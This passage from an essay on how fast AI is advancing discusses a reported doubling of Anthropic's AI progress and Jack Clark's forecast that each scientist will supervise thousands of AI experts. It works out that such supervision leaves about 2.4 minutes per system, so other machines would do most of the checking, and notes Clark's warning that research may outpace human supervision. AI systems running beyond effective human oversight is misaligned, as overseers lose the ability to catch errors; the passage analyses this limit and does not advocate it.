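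The evidence may also be changing faster than the arguments. In November 2026, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had just acknowledged its AI might be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If so, that would be a change from September, when the company reported no sustained doubling. A doubling would still be far less than the tenfold acceleration of all technology that Grace and colleagues asked about.

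Clark expects people to keep an important role. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes his prediction that every scientist will be able to supervise "hundreds or thousands of like-minded experts". A scientist who spent a 40-hour week supervising a thousand of them would have 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough to give each one a task, but seldom enough to find a mistake in a week of its work, so other machines would do most of the checking. Clark also warned that such systems may do research at speeds that people struggle to supervise.
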